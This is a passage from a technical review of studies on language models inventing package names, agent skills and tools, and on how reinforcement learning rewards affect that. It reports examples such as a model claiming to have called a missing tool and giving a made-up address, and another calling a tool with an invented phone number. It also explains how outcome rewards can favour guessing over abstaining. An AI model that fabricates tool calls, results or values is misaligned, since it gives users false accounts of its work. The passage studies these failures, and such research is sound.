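The reward was calculated from the code's text, without running it. Valid Python scored 3.5 × *similarity* − 1.5, where *similarity* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text matches the correct code. Invalid Python scored −2, and a separate term rewarded the right output format. This rule barely penalises an invented name that looks like the real one. If the correct answer is `torch.linalg.lstsq(a, b)` and the model writes `torch.linalg.lstsqr(a, b)`, the texts differ by one character in 25, so the similarity is about 0.96 and the score is about 1.86 out of a possible 2. But a stricter reward for exact matches worked less well, improving Qwen's result by 1.1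 points instead of 7.4 under the same algorithm, GRPO. Wu and colleagues suggest that under the strict rule all the attempts at a task often got the same score, which gave GRPO no training signal.

Wu and colleagues did not report invented APIs separately in *ReCode*. Every test prompt included the update, so the paper shows that reinforcement learning can help a model apply new information, but not that it can supply information the model lacks. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on other APIs does not supply that information, since it helped little without documentation.

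Wu and colleagues think the original errors arose because the models relied on outdated knowledge from pretraining. Later training removed some of these errors without changing the pretraining, so a low error rate after post-training doesn't show that pretraining was sound. GPT-5.5, for example, invents far fewer PyTorch names than GPT-4.1, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave it more recent code in pretraining or trained it afterwards to avoid names it was unsure of.

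## Package names: the same test in 2024 and 2026

Researchers have measured invented package names more thoroughly than other invented APIs because attackers can register the names. Two large studies, about two years apart, used the same prompts. Comparing their results might show whether newer models invent fewer packages and which stage of training caused any change.

In the first study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and Llama 2 70B wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the code, then asked the model that wrote it which packages the code required and which would help with the original problem. They counted a name as invented if it was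 missing from a January 2024 list of packages on PyPI (the Python registry) or npm (the JavaScript registry).

Of the 2.23 million package names collected, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. The follow-up questions gave the models little room to abstain, because the instructions required the reply to begin with a package name unless the prompt contained no code to examine.

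Few of the invented names were deleted packages that a model could have learned from old training data. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI since 2020–2022, and the models wrote only 133 of them. Confusion between languages was a larger source, as 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times; 43% of the packages came back every time and 39% never did. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't reduce the inventions, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer. Post-training can make a model's probable answers even more probable, as it did with Mistral-7B's factual errors, but Spracklen and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training.

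When asked yes-or-no questions about whether a name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested could tell real names from their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. This result is the hardest to explain by missing knowledge, because these models had some information that the names were wrong and wrote them anyway. A habit of always answering would explain that, but so would the instruction to begin with a package name.

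### The 2026 results and the effect of refusals

In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models from four developers and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, replaces all his earlier figures. For this version he checked the names against the live registries, using two interfaces per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if every check failed to find it. The 2,282 distinct invented names include 25 that someone registered after the models wrote them.

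The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Refusals, % of answers | Answers with an invented package, % of all | Same, % of answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 1.27 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 18.77 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 8.11 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 1.97 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
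| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 31.51 | 2.15 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented packages among the five models when measured by mentions, but the lowest when measured by answers. This is partly because refusals count as answers but contain no package names. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4-mini ranks third by answers. The remaining difference between the two rankings comes from how many packages each model mentions. The published figures imply about 0.7 mentions per non-refused answer for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet has more chances to invent a package in each answer.

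The "refusal" category doesn't measure abstention, because it includes empty replies and the reply "none", which may be correct because some Stack Overflow questions don't need code. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money and did not test whether this caused the refusals.

The choice of measure matters for attribution because a developer could halve the share of answers with an invented package by training the model to refuse half of all prompts at random, without teaching it anything about packages. Random refusals don't lower the share of package mentions that are invented, but a model that mostly refuses hard prompts will look better by that measure too.

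### The 104 names that all five models invent

All five models invented 104 names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the distinct invented names but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. In 2024, 81% of distinct invented names came from only one model each. The two findings are compatible because a count of distinct names gives equal weight to a name that one model wrote once and a name that every model writes repeatedly. Churilov gives no comparable figure for 2026, so it is unclear whether models now agree more than they did in 2024.

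He suggests two reasons for the agreement. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and all the developers train on similar public text. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, but they are part of its main package and nobody can install them separately. In both cases the wrong name would come from pretraining, and post-training at any one company would not remove it from the others' models.

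Copied post-training data could have the same effect. If one developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model, the training data includes any names invented in those answers. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 (34%) of the 1,005 names that either invented. This was by far the largest overlap, compared with an average of 22% across all pairs. Churilov says he can't tell whether shared data or similar naming habits caused this, and he draws no conclusion about who might have copied from whom.

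The two Claude models had an overlap of only 18%, one of the lowest, even though they come from the same developer and presumably share more training data than any other pair. This complicates both explanations and shows that shared data alone doesn't predict which names two models will have in common.

A third possibility is that the names come from the prompts. All five models received the same prompts, some of which name a library. One example that Spracklen and colleagues published asks for a rate limiter for Flask, a web framework, "using the 'limiter' library", although the well-known package is called Flask-Limiter. A model can copy a wrong name from its prompt without any special training data. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) put made-up package names into prompts for eight small open models,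 and the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov reports how many of the invented names already appeared in the prompts. Until someone checks, the 104 names are weaker evidence for a shared source in pretraining than they seem.

Some of the 104 names may not be errors, since five models will also agree on a name when it is correct. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier version of the list because they came only from valid Python imports. The mapping he used to find them covers about 1,157 common import names, so it can miss others. He applied no such correction to JavaScript, where a program that imports `@ember/service` without trying to install it may be valid Ember code.

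### Prompts about recent packages

Spracklen and colleagues split their prompts by date, with Stack Overflow questions from 2023 counted as recent and those from earlier years as older. The recent package prompts covered packages that first ranked among the most downloaded in 2023. All 16 models invented more Python packages on the recent prompts, by about 10% on average. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.) The researchers attributed the difference at least partly to knowledge cutoffs, a reasonable explanation for models trained on little or no data from 2023.

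The training cutoff can hardly explain the same pattern in 2026. Churilov found invented names in 5.44% of mentions for recent package prompts and 4.79% for older ones. For Stack Overflow questions, the rates were 3.10% and 2.28%. All five models did worse on the recent prompts of both kinds. Churilov doesn't list their cutoffs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, more than a year and a half after the newest prompts. The other four also came out in 2025 or later, so their training data is unlikely to stop at 2022. If the cutoff had caused the gap, the gap should have mostly closed by 2026. Instead, the relative gaps are 14% and 36%, no smaller than in 2024 if the 10% was also a relative figure.

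Rarity is a better explanation, as with recent library functions. Packages that first became popular in 2023 are probably still rarer in public code than packages that were already popular. The older Stack Overflow questions are also the most upvoted ones from many years, so the training data probably contains their answers many times. But neither study counted how often the packages occur in training code, and the recent questions may be harder. A reward for guessing would produce a similar gap.

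### Size, data and post-training changed together

The rate of invented package names has barely fallen for commercial models. Their average in 2024 was 5.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate in Python was 3.59%, about the same as the best 2026 model's. The large drop is among open models, from 21.7% for those tested in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study.

Part of that change may come from a difference in method. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the follow-up questions used in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo produced about four Python names per prompt in 2024, many of them in reply to a direct request for package names, while the 2026 models averaged about one or fewer. Two patterns also reversed. The invention rate was higher for JavaScript in 2024 and for Python in 2026. Stack Overflow questions produced more invented names than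 the package prompts in 29 of the 30 tests in 2024, but fewer for every model in 2026. The models may have changed, but the direct requests may also have contributed, because a model that has to name a package for a question that needs none is more likely to invent one.

Smaller counting choices can matter just as much. Djire and colleagues found that treating Python's built-in modules, such as `os`, as missing packages raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 points. Churilov checked his candidates for built-in module names and found none.

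Even if the whole fall is real, several changes could have produced it, including an increase in model size. Djire and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that they still invented 16.1% to 47.9% of packages. In each of three model families, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than any DeepSeek model in the 2024 study. Size doesn't always help, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov could not test whether post-training was the reason.

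Post-training alone could also account for the fall. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on model answers with the invented packages removed. Its rate of invented packages dropped from 16.14% to 2.66%, lower than that of any model in the 2026 study, with no change to its pretraining. CodeLlama 7B went from 26.28% to 10.27%. The paper doesn't mention holding back any prompts for the test, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. The fine-tuning also cut DeepSeek's score on the HumanEval programming exercises from 51.4% to 25.3%.

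Another comparison points the same way. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, gave 11 models 455 prompts in each of three languages and measured how many of the answers contained an invented package. Three of the models belong to the Llama 3.1 70B family, so they have the same size and presumably the same pretraining:

| Model | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|
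| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.78% |
| Dracarys, a coding version from Abacus.AI | 12.75% |
| Nemotron, a version from NVIDIA | 1.76% |

Krishna and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it is more useful for attribution than most of the others. If the three models share their pretraining, later training changed the rate more than tenfold. It might have taught Nemotron to avoid doubtful names, or just made it use fewer packages, but the paper doesn't report how many packages each model named. In JavaScript and Rust, Nemotron's rate of 0.22% corresponds to a single answer out of 455.

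Krishna and colleagues compare coding models with general ones, but this comparison is weaker evidence about training stages. Coding models invented packages in 30.22% of Python answers and general models in 14.64%, with similar ratios in JavaScript and Rust. But five of the six coding models had 15 billion parameters or fewer, while the five general models included GPT-4o and two with 70 billion. Without GPT-4o, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that there is probably no meaningful difference, though the remaining ten models are too few to rule one out. A coding model may also have seen more code in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both, so even a clear difference would not identify the stage responsible.

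The effect of better pretraining data is the hardest to isolate. Results on cloud APIs suggest that models make fewer errors when their training data covers more of the real interface, but nobody outside the companies knows how many package names were in the 2026 models' training data. DeepSeek V3.2 differs from its 2024 predecessors in size, data and post-training, and the two package studies include no model that changed in only one of these.

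### Invented skill names, with and without an agent

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agent skills, which are small sets of instructions that an agent can download to learn a task. They sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to four standalone models and eight agents, then looked for each recommended name in skill registries and on GitHub. On average, 36.0% of the distinct names from standalone models and 36.9% of those from agents did not exist.

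Missing knowledge explains much of this. Anthropic published the standard for these skills in December 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of every model except Claude Opus 4.7. The others could not have learned the names in pretraining and had to search for them or guess. Their guesses drew on what they had learned in pretraining, and 15% of the invented names matched real packages on PyPI or npm. Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, ran without search and still invented 36.7% of its names. Yuan and colleagues conclude that newer training data doesn't remove the problem. But the standard was only about a month old at the cutoff, so Opus 4.7's training data can't have included many of the 1.7 million skills that one registry now lists.

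The models also could not distinguish the names they had invented from real ones. When Yuan and colleagues asked whether a skill existed, the models answered no for about 90% of names, real or invented, and their balanced accuracy was 51%, where chance is 50%. The models tested in 2024 did better with Python packages, possibly because they had seen many of the real packages in training.

The nearly equal averages for standalone models and agents are misleading, because the two groups contain different models. Half of the agents ran on small open models that the researchers did not test alone. Two models appear in both groups:

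| Model | Used in | Invented, % of distinct names | Distinct invented names | Requests with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alone | 49.4% | 2,982 | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 34.6% | 81 | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Alone | 6.5% | 363 | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 25.5% | 1,193 | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenCode | 23.3% | 287 | 92.2% |

Sonnet's rate of invented package names fell inside an agent, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose. The size of Sonnet's drop also depends on the measure. In Claude Code, its rate fell by less than a third, but the number of names it invented fell by 97% because it recommended hardly any packages.

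Each model presumably had the same weights in every row, so these differences come from the harness, including its instructions and search tool, and not from training. GPT-5.4-mini used a built-in search when run alone and SearXNG inside both agents. The lenient-environment explanation concerns the harness a developer uses during reinforcement learning, when the outcome of each call changes the weights. A model could have learned to invent names in a lenient harness during training and still invent few in a strict one today.

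## The Reasoning Trap: invented tools measured during reinforcement learning

Researchers have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether that training makes it invent tools. Yin and colleagues did this in October 2025, and theirs still appears to be the closest published test of this. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on synthetic tasks that require tools. When asked for a tool it did not have, the model hallucinated 34.8% of the time before this training and 90.2% of the time afterwards.

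The increase is so large that the training almost certainly caused it. It is less clear which feature of the training was responsible and how many of the hallucinations were invented tools.

### What the benchmark counts

The benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools from an existing collection of agent safety tests. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote a request that a model could answer correctly only by calling that tool. Each request appears in two tasks. In the first, the model has no tools, and its system prompt is just "You are a helpful assistant." In the second, it has one irrelevant tool, such as `update_calibration` for a request to change a vehicle's route. In both tasks, the correct response is to say that the necessary tool isn't available. DeepSeek-R1 judges the answers, and Yin and colleagues agreed with the vast majority of the judgements they checked by hand.

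Some of the no-tool requests name the missing tool. One asks the model to use `get_restaurant_address` to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. The model made up the call's result, but the user had supplied the tool's name. A request like this tests whether a model accepts the false assumption that the tool is available, which is a different failure from making up a package name like `react-codeshift`. Other requests, such as the one for the time in Park Forest Village, name no tool, so a model that calls one has to make up the name.

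The judge's instructions also count more than invented tools as hallucinations. An answer counts if the model claims to have the tool, calls it or tries to write it. A direct answer that doesn't mention a tool also counts, because the model can't know the answer. In the second task, so does a call to the real but irrelevant tool, which means a model could have a 100% hallucination rate on that task without inventing any tools. For example, one trained model tried to change a project's end date by calling `adjust_vehicle_route`, the only tool on offer.

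### Training on tool tasks and on mathematics

Yin and colleagues based the tool training on ReCall, an existing method, and used its synthetic dataset, SynTool. Each SynTool task gives the model some tools and a question it can answer by combining them. The model writes its reasoning and tool calls, a sandbox runs the calls and returns the results, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The reward depends only on the outcome.

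The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same task. It turns the reward *r*ᵢ of each attempt *i* into an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the attempts at that task. The update makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

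The table shows hallucination rates for the original model and for versions trained on SynTool, along with each version's reward on SynTool's validation tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8% | 54.7% | – |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning (ReCall-7B) | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
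| ReCall-7B told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. Both hallucination rates rose steadily during the run, along with the reward. All the checkpoints came from the same model, so the rise can't be due to differences in size or pretraining data, which could explain the results of the package name comparisons.

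The experiment doesn't show where the original 34.8% came from. It started from an instruct model that had already been through Alibaba's own post-training, so the behaviour could have come from that post-training or from pretraining. Separating the two would require a comparison that starts with the base model.

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the same instruct model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose again, although the paper shows the increases only in a plot. The training included no tool calls, so the rise can't have come from a lenient environment that repaired or ignored bad calls, or from the model learning the names of training tools.

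But part of the rise may come from models making up answers without claiming to use a tool. Mathematics training rewards a definite final answer to every question, so a trained model might state a made-up address, which the judge would count as a tool hallucination. The published example from the GSM8K model doesn't settle this. The model claimed to have used `get_restaurant_address` and gave an address in "Anytown", but the original model had used almost the same words to give an address in "Foodville".

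### How the reward favours a guess

Outcome rewards can teach a model to guess even when most of its guesses fail. Suppose a model attempts a difficult but solvable task eight times. One guess succeeds, five fail, and the model abstains in the other two attempts. The table gives the GRPO advantage of each attempt under two scoring rules. Both rules score a success as 1 and an abstention as 0.

| Attempt | Advantage if a wrong guess scores 0 | Advantage if a wrong guess scores −1 |
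|---|---|---|
| The correct guess | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Each of the five wrong guesses | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Each of the two abstentions | −0.38 | +0.71 |

Under the first rule, GRPO discourages an abstention exactly as much as a wrong guess. The six guesses have a combined advantage of +0.76 and the two abstentions −0.76, so the update favours guessing even though only one of the six was right. If each wrong guess is penalised by 1, the totals become −1.41 for guesses and +1.41 for abstentions, and the update favours abstaining.

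A small penalty wouldn't be enough to discourage guessing. With a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong guess, guessing would still be worthwhile whenever it succeeded more than about 9% of the time, and here it succeeds 17% of the time. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents on a stricter scale, which gives 20 points for success and deducts 10 for a hallucination. As a training reward, this scale would make guessing worthwhile only above a one-in-three chance of success, leaving aside the paper's further deduction for unnecessary calls.

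This incentive can't directly teach a model to call a missing tool. If no attempt can succeed, they all score zero under the first rule, and GRPO gets no signal from the task. The model must have learned the habit on solvable tasks and carried it over to tasks where the tool is missing. SynTool and GSM8K are well suited to teaching this habit because every task has an answer and abstaining never earns a reward.

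Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, explains the GSM8K result by arguing that a reward of zero for anything except the right number teaches the model always to produce a number, and that the model then does the equivalent when it should decline. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of Yin and colleagues' results, not a separate test. A direct test would add unanswerable problems to GSM8K and reward the model for declining them.

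*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a similar experiment outside tool use. The reinforcement learning included unanswerable questions and rewarded the model for handling them well. During training, the model abstained more often on those questions, explained better what was missing, and became more accurate on the answerable ones. Ravikumar's explanation predicts this increase in abstention. The result also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model less likely to abstain.

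### Reasoning as a separate cause

Yin and colleagues blame reasoning itself, whichever method produces it. Part of their evidence is the model trained on SynTool without a reasoning step. Its hallucination rates rose by only 7 and 9 percentage points, compared with 55 and 45 points for the model that reasoned. They also compared models that reason before answering with versions that don't:

| Models compared | No tool: without reasoning | No tool: with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without reasoning | Irrelevant tool: with reasoning |
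|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 Instruct and Thinking | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |
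| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |

The direction is the same in every row, but some of the differences are tiny. For example, Qwen3-8B's count on the no-tool task rises from about 12 answers to 16, out of 296.

The first two rows are the most informative because each compares one model with its thinking mode off and on. The weights are identical, so a difference in training can't explain the result. Writing out its reasoning seems to make Qwen3-8B more likely to misuse an irrelevant tool, but the effect is much smaller for the 32B model. The system prompts differed slightly, since the one for reasoning models told them to think before calling functions.

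The other rows compare separately trained models. Yin and colleagues say that reasoning versions are "typically" trained from the instruct versions, but they don't establish this for each pair. The last row is the least reliable. The distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and DeepSeek probably started it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, rather than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If so, the two models differ in pretraining as well as in reasoning, and the jump from 34.8% to 74.3% can't be attributed to distillation alone.

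*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) made cleaner comparisons, though without tools. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The paper compared two reasoning models with the instruct models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Correct abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Both had learned from written examples of reasoning, so a model can become worse at abstaining without further reinforcement learning of its own. The models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

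Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, a series of models trained in stages from Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training as a whole improved abstention, except on questions that left out necessary context, which are probably the closest equivalent to a request for a missing tool. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made abstention worse. Because the comparison follows one model from its base version through each stage, it is better evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of finished models, although it measures abstention rather than invented tools.

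### Did the reasoning model just learn more?

Another weakness of the SynTool comparison is that the model trained with reasoning reached a reward of 0.45, while the one trained without it reached only 0.28. The second model may have hallucinated less because it had learned less about using tools. Across the three trained versions with clearly different rewards, the no-tool hallucination rate rose with the reward, from 41.4% at 0.28 to 55.8% at 0.34 and 90.2% at 0.45. This pattern is consistent with hallucination depending on how much tool use a model has learned, but three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the middle one also had preference training.

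A fairer comparison would use a checkpoint from early in the reasoning run, when its reward was also about 0.28. If that checkpoint already hallucinated far more than 41.4% of the time, reasoning would be the more likely cause. If its rate were close to 41.4%, the amount learned would be enough to explain the difference.

In part, reinforcement learning may simply teach a model to call tools more readily. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with tools available and rewarded only the outcome. The model's average number of tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the paper estimated the problems needed. These calls went to a real tool, but a model with this habit might also make calls when the right tool is missing.

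A model may also learn to respond to features of the prompt unrelated to the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to call a tool whenever the prompt contained a superficial cue that had coincided with high reward. This happened only with tools the agents had already learned to use reliably. ReCall-7B may have learned a similar association. In SynTool, a list of tools always comes with a task that needs them, so the model could have learned to call a tool whenever it sees a list. That would explain its 100% failure rate with an irrelevant tool without giving reasoning a special role. It would not explain the rise after GSM8K training, which had no tool lists.

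Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by measuring how similar the model's internal representations were before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. After GSM8K training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. They interpret this as damage to the representations that keep tool use reliable.

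The paper's appendix weakens that interpretation. SynTool training produced the highest hallucination rates, but similarity in the first few layers fell to about 0.86–0.88 for both tool tasks and mathematics problems. The training had not changed tool representations much more than mathematics representations. A change in representations can also accompany hallucination without causing it.

### Preference training and its cost

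Yin and colleagues tried to repair ReCall-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO). When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred answer was to say so, and the rejected one was to make up a call and its result. When the tool was available, the preferred answer was to use it, and the rejected one was to refuse without good reason.

This cut the no-tool hallucination rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the 34.8% before tool training. The reward on SynTool fell by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34, even though half of the scheme was meant to preserve tool use. Telling the model to use only the tools provided barely reduced either the reward or the hallucinations.

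*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar drawback in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3B model to abstain raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Every configuration without this kind of fine-tuning attempted at least 78.7%. Other models correctly answered many of the questions it declined.

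Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off between reliability and capability as fundamental. In their experiment, one round of preference training reduced capability, but that is not enough to show that the trade-off is fundamental. Accuracy and abstention improved together in *Abstain-R1*, and a later study reported a similar result with tools.

### A second laboratory, with different training data

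Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *StateAlign*, used Yin and colleagues' benchmark to test models that they had trained themselves. They also measured accuracy on multi-turn tool tasks from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. These are their results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.8% | 28.2% | 45.5% |
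| GRPO on ordinary tool data | 63.3% | 37.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO on modified tool data | 55.6% | 26.6% | 51.9% |
| Rewards for whole interactions, modified data | 62.2% | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| StateAlign, modified data | 56.1% | 25.0% | 55.2% |

GRPO on ordinary tool data increased both hallucination rates, as it did for Yin and colleagues, but by much less: 3.5 and 9 points. Only about 1% of the example responses in that dataset dealt with a request that the available tools couldn't fulfil.

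Lu and colleagues then modified existing examples so that calling a tool immediately was no longer always right. In some, they removed a detail the user had supplied, so the model had to ask for it. In others, they removed the necessary tool, so the model had to decline. These impossible requests made up 6.5% of the new data. After GRPO on this data, both hallucination rates were lower than in the released model, and multi-turn accuracy was higher than after training on the ordinary data.

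This comparison is the most useful in the study because both runs used the same starting model and type of reward. Whether hallucination rose or fell depended on the training examples, which suggests that reinforcement learning of reasoning does not inevitably cause tool hallucination.

The training run in the fourth row of the table used the modified data but rewarded the model for completing a short interaction. Both hallucination rates ended up slightly above those of the released model, so the modified data did not lower them under every reward.

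StateAlign adds a second training signal. It pairs two versions of a situation, for example one where the user has given an order number and one where the user hasn't. A fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely each token of the answer is in each version. If a token has a probability of 0.3 in the actual situation and 0.2 in the other, its score is ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.4, and training makes the token more likely. A token that is more likely in the other situation gets a negative score. StateAlign can therefore discourage a sentence that assumes a missing value even when the final outcome is good.

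The differences between the Qwen3-8B versions are mostly a few points on 296 requests, so they may be partly due to chance. Lu and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. StateAlign had a far larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's rate fell from 72.6% to 15.7% with no tool and from 98.8% to 42.6% with an irrelevant one, while its multi-turn accuracy rose from 8.0% to 26.1%.

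The two laboratories also got different results for the same released model, Qwen3-8B. Lu and colleagues measured a no-tool rate of 59.8%, while Yin and colleagues reported 4.1% with thinking off and 5.4% with it on. Lu and colleagues used a different DeepSeek model as the judge and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, but it isn't clear that either choice accounts for such a large gap. Rates on this benchmark are therefore comparable only within one study.

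One of the paper's tests helps separate guessing from missing knowledge. It gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a necessary value. The model's reasoning mentioned the missing value in 95% of its answers, but only 65% asked the user for it. In one case, the model decided to ask for a phone number and then called `setup2FA` with "+1234567890", which nobody had provided. The model invented a value for a real parameter, not an API, but it had already identified what was missing, so more pretraining data about the interface would not have prevented the error.

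Other work suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the rest of the training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either alone tends to increase it. The survey describes the question as unsettled.

None of these experiments tested how the strictness of the training environment affects invented tool calls. Yin and colleagues changed the training tasks and the use of reasoning, and Lu and colleagues changed the data and the reward, but neither compared an environment that rejects invalid calls with one that tolerates them. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented tool calls became rarer under GRPO in an environment that rejected unknown tool names, the opposite of what happened to ReCall-7B. However, the two training set-ups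 differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to strictness.

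## gpt-oss: calls to tools that existed only in training

Yin and colleagues could follow a model through reinforcement learning because they ran the training themselves. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's models, but a finished model may still call tools by names it learned in training. If a private tool's name appeared nowhere in public text before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have learned it from public pretraining data, so a call to that tool can be evidence that it learned the name in post-training.

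The name also has to be hard to guess. Any code model could come up with `read_file`, so a call to it is weak evidence that the tool existed in training. Repeated calls to the same name aren't conclusive either, because models also repeat their guesses, as Spracklen and colleagues found with package names.

The best-documented case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2024.

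### The missing patch tool

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness, it solved 26%. Mavrin found in the logs that the model had called `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness did not define that tool.

The earliest known public description of this tool is in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, which MacCallum and Lee published on 14 April 2025, ten months after the gpt-oss cutoff. The guide includes code for `apply_patch` and describes it as a reference implementation of the tool OpenAI used in training GPT-4.1, an earlier model, but other evidence connects the tool to gpt-oss. The chat program in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* repository has an option to enable `apply_patch`. *[apply_patch] freeform apply_patch tool*, a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, kept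 a separate definition of the tool for gpt-oss because these models couldn't use the new format.

The name `apply_patch` alone is weak evidence of where the calls came from, because public code used it long before 2024. For example, the Python library jsonpatch has a function with that name. The patch format is more distinctive. A patch begins with the line `*** Begin Patch` and locates each change by the surrounding code instead of by line number, and the guide describes the format to GPT-4.1 as unique to the task. If the 860 calls used this format, they would be strong evidence of post-training, but Mavrin doesn't report what they contained.

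He also doesn't say whether the model called `apply_patch` as a separate tool or as a shell command. The guide shows GPT-4.1 calling it as a shell command, inside a call to a general Python tool. A model that does this could try the command in any harness with a shell, and constrained decoding wouldn't stop it.

The published code also shows how the training tool handles imperfect patches. If the context lines in a patch don't match the file exactly, the code tries again while ignoring spaces at the ends of the lines, and then at the beginnings as well. It rejects lines it can't parse. Tolerating mismatched spaces might teach a model to be careless about them, but it can't explain calls to `apply_patch` in a harness that lacks the tool, because the name was valid in training however strict the tool was about the patch.

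### What gpt-oss calls when it has no tools

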